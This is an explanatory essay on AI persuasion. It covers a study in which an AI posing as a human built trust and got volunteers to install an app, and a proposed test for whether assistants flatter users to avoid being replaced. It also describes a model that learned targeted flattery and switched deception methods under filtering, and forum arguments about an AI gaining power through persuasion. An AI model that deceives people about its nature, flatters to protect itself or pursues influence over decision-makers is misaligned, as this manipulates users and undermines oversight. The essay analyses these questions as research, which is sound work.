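These results count against the idea that a pleasant manner holds an audience. After the kind goodbye, people who had spent 15 minutes with a friendly companion left in 16 seconds on average. An unanswered question, or the awkwardness of walking out on someone who was still talking, kept them longer. The woman with the heat pump could get another minute or so from the man next door by calling "one more thing" as he reached for his door handle, but he might not be listening. De Freitas and colleagues measured how long people stayed, but not whether they became easier to persuade.

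### A week of texting with a person and an AI

Romance-baiting scammers befriend people by text, then lead them into fake investments. The friendly stage is usually the longest and can last for months, according to WIRED's *AI scammers are better at building trust than humans* (2026). Crime syndicates run many of these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, where people trafficked there do much of the texting. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* and found that the syndicates already use language models widely. The researchers then tested whether an AI could build trust as well as a person.

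The researchers told volunteers, mostly from a university community, that the study was about how people form relationships online. For a week, each volunteer spent at least 15 minutes a day texting with each of two partners. The volunteers believed that both were people, but one was an AI that used Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o. Both partners followed the same general plan for building a friendship and kept it platonic. On the seventh day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless phone app. A university ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers explained it to everyone at the end.

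Twenty-two people completed the week. About 10 of them (46%) did what the AI asked, and about 4 (18%) did what the human asked.

The volunteers also trusted the AI more overall (p = .007). Its lead was clearest on emotional trust (p = .004) and on how connected they felt (p = .020). Its leads on how reliable the partner seemed (p = .076) and on a scale designed for trust in online settings (p = .085) could be due to chance.

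#### How far 22 people can take the argument

Gressel and colleagues describe the gap in compliance as significant, but with so few people, that depends on whether the four who installed the human's app also installed the AI's. If all four did, six people complied only with the AI and nobody complied only with the human. Chance would produce a split that lopsided about 3% of the time. If one of the four refused the AI, the split would be seven to one, and chance would produce one at least that lopsided about 7% of the time, which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance. The trust ratings are firmer evidence because they provide more information about each person.

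The two partners also recommended different apps, the human a puzzle game and the AI a productivity tool, and gave different pretexts for them. Some volunteers may have just preferred the tool.

The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who befriended participants as part of their job. Gressel and colleagues note that real scammers have months of practice and are often desperate, so they may be better at it. The experiment therefore shows that an AI could outdo ordinary, briefly trained people. Ten other participants enrolled and then withdrew, so the 22 who stayed may have been unusually fond of texting.

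#### What the AI did better

Most volunteers sent far more messages to the AI than to the human, typically 70% to 80% of their total. They could write more than the daily minimum, so this is some evidence that people give more time to a partner they like. But writing to a partner can also create the liking, and an AI always replies.

One volunteer called the AI a very good listener and said "it made me feel heard and understood". Another found its company "almost addictive". These comments seem to conflict with the canvassing experiment by Santoro's team, in which good listening made people like the canvassers more without making their story more persuasive. But the canvassers were trying to change people's opinions after ten minutes, whereas after a week the AI asked for a small favor, which people might do just to please a friend.

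The experiment still can't show that warmth was responsible, because it didn't test a cold or distracted version of the AI. A dull AI that wrote just as often might have persuaded as many people to install the app.

The AI's success also depended on deceiving the volunteers into thinking it was human. Some briefly suspected that a partner was an AI, but nearly all of them dismissed the idea. When the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight, since oddities that people had excused during the week looked obvious once they knew. The task was also much easier by then, because the volunteers only had to choose between two partners rather than suspect unprompted that either was an AI.

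Installing a free app is a much smaller step than sending someone your savings. The researchers couldn't ethically ask volunteers for money, and they warn against reading 46% as a forecast of how many people would lose money. They suggest that real victims may be less used to the internet than university volunteers and so easier to deceive. But volunteers in a study also have a reason to do as they're asked that a scammer's target doesn't have.

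### Would an AI flatter for its own ends?

In both cases, people could have supplied the purpose. The companies earn money when users stay, and the researchers told the AI to ask for the favor. A separate question is whether an AI system would flatter someone for a purpose nobody gave it, such as keeping a user from replacing it.

Chatbots also flatter people by default, so evidence of strategic flattery would have to show that a system flatters more when doing so would help it achieve a goal. Suppose the woman with the heat pump asks an assistant for its opinion of a mediocre letter to her neighbor. A researcher could run the same conversation many times, changing only one remark, and have judges who can't see that remark score the praise from 0 to 10. The scores here are invented.

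| What she mentions in passing | Habitual flatterer | Instrumental flatterer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7 | 5 |
| She will decide tomorrow whether to replace her printer | 7 | 5 |
| She will decide tomorrow whether to replace this assistant | 7 | 8 |

The habitual flatterer gives more praise on average (7 compared with 6), but only the other one adjusts its praise to what it could gain. The printer is included to check whether any mention of a decision makes the assistant kinder.

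An assistant that flatters as a means to an end should also flatter less when flattery stops serving that end. If a user says she gets rid of assistants that flatter her, it should become blunt. An obedient assistant would too, so to tell the two apart, the researcher would need another conversation in which the user asks for bluntness but has no say over which assistant she uses.

Even the full pattern would have an innocent explanation. Language models learn from human writing, in which people are often nicer to whoever decides their future, and a model might imitate this without pursuing a goal. Stronger evidence of a goal would come from blocking the flattery and seeing whether the system tries another way to achieve the same end, such as criticizing the alternative assistant. A system with only a habit of praise wouldn't start criticizing competitors just because praise had stopped working.

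The training experiment by Williams and colleagues, in which a model learned to flatter only the users on whom flattery worked, comes closest to this. The model also switched methods when the researchers filtered out one kind of deception. But the researchers had rewarded it for winning users' approval, and it learned the switch through further training rather than working it out during a conversation. The experiment therefore doesn't show a system with aims beyond its reward.

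The audit of companion apps fits the same pattern more loosely. The five apps that used emotional appeals all sold premium features at the time, while Flourish, the only app that didn't use them, sold none. That would be expected if the money mattered, but with only six apps, something else about Flourish could explain the difference, such as its focus on mental health. In any case, the gain goes to the company.

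The sycophancy tests that OpenAI and Anthropic run on their models mostly measure how often a model flatters people, not whether it does so to get something from them. A low score is somewhat reassuring, because a model that rarely flatters anyone can't be gaining much from flattery. But a model could still score low if it flattered only the few people who could do something for it.

### Could a more charming AI move almost anyone?

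AI systems already change minds in text conversations more than expert humans do, a result Clark (2026) calls "definitive" in *Import AI 462*. Writers on the forum LessWrong and related sites have argued about whether a far more charming system could get nearly anyone to do nearly anything.

*Slightly super persuasion will do*, a LessWrong post, argues that human abilities are enough for an AI to gain enormous power, because they were enough for Napoleon, Lenin and Hitler. The AI could back several ambitious people at once, drop the ones who failed and put more effort into the ones who made progress. It could wait years for a crisis, as Lenin did. It could also begin with the heads of AI companies, who, according to the post, are already inclined to think well of their own systems.

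One reader of the post imagines an AI that is like an extremely likeable friend but isn't especially clever. Several talented people become attached to it, as some users did to GPT-4o, and do difficult things for it, perhaps without being asked. The reader doubts this would be easy, because the people who become attached to chatbots don't seem to be the engineers and security experts such a plan would need.

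As evidence that people are easy to persuade, the post points out that chatbots have already drawn some users into delusions that damaged their lives. That shows only what can happen to a few vulnerable people. Another LessWrong post, *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, responds to a similar argument by saying that such cases are fairly rare and that forums about AI attract them.

#### Walking away

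The main reply is that people aren't passive. In *Slightly super persuasion will do*, a friend of the writer objects that humans adapt to new tricks in a way that software doesn't, and that society pushes back. *Levels of superpersuasion* adds that conversation limits what even a brilliant persuader can do, just as a chess program far better than any human would lose to a mediocre player if it could use only half its pieces. It also argues that a user can leave if a chatbot becomes unpleasant: "I can simply close my laptop and walk away". A mother who wants flowers on Mother's Day has an advantage that no chatbot has, because her child will have to face her afterward.

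The same post argues that people persuade one another largely by offering things, such as money, status or romance, and that an AI has few of these to give. It also argues that skill probably wasn't the main reason famous persuaders succeeded. Rasputin, for example, gained influence over a Russian empress who was isolated and desperate to help her sick son, and less impressionable people then killed him.

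The experiments partly support each side. People did stop talking to Jessie, and even the most effective trick delayed them by less than a minute and a half. But Gressel's volunteers were also free to stop, and they wrote more to the AI. The argument that people know it is only a machine also failed there, because the volunteers didn't know. People can compare sources, too, but they need a reason to start, and in Hackenburg's debating experiment their suspicion that a partner was making things up was almost unrelated to how often the partner was wrong.

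#### Whether resistance grows with pressure

*My brush with superhuman persuasion* describes an informal test of how people resist persuasion. Its author opened a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money, on whether anyone could persuade him to settle it as "yes". He promised to try hard to settle it as "no". For a month, traders on both sides tried bribes, threats, jokes and pictures of cats. He had privately put the chance of "yes" at about 20%, but he eventually settled it that way. The main reasons were about $4,000 in donations to charity and the efforts of a trader named Tony, who had a side bet with his son and turned out to be pleasant company in person.

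One writer concluded that persuasion is "thermostatic": the harder one side pushed, the harder the other pushed back. A reader objected that peer pressure works the other way, since each person who joins in makes the next more likely to. Both can be right, because pushback requires opponents who notice the effort and care about the outcome. Markets and elections have such opponents, but when someone is alone with a companion app, no one else is there to push back.

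This matters a great deal to the plan of backing many people at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI has a 1% chance of winning over each suitable person it approaches. After 200 independent attempts, it would have an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Now suppose the AI is just as charming, but its targets hear about one another and the chance halves after every ten attempts. The overall chance would then be only about 18%, and further attempts would add almost nothing.

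The post also concluded that frontier AI was not superhuman at persuasion, but it was written before the 2026 experiments against debaters and canvassers. Its objection to such experiments still has some force: shifting a stranger's opinion on a survey is much easier than getting someone to do what he has firmly decided not to do. The author wanted to reserve the term "superhuman" for the harder task.

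#### Where the two sides differ

The disagreement is smaller than it looks. *Levels of superpersuasion* considers it unlikely that an AI could hypnotize people or control their behavior, but doesn't rule out one that is as persuasive as the most charismatic leaders in history and can talk to huge numbers of people individually. The argument in *Slightly super persuasion will do* requires nothing stronger. The sources still disagree about whether such leaders can be created on demand or need the right moment, and whether an AI would have access to enough people. The skeptical post notes that people can restrict that access.

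Usefulness may matter more than charm. A commenter in a discussion titled *What level of capabilities are we talking about here?* suggests that an AI wouldn't need to be very persuasive if it had already earned decision-makers' trust by being useful to them in many areas. That fits with Kadambi and colleagues, who found that people's trust in a chatbot depended more on competence than on warmth. It also weakens the argument that an AI has nothing to offer. A minister will find it harder to dismiss an adviser that has been right about the last 50 decisions than one that merely flatters her.
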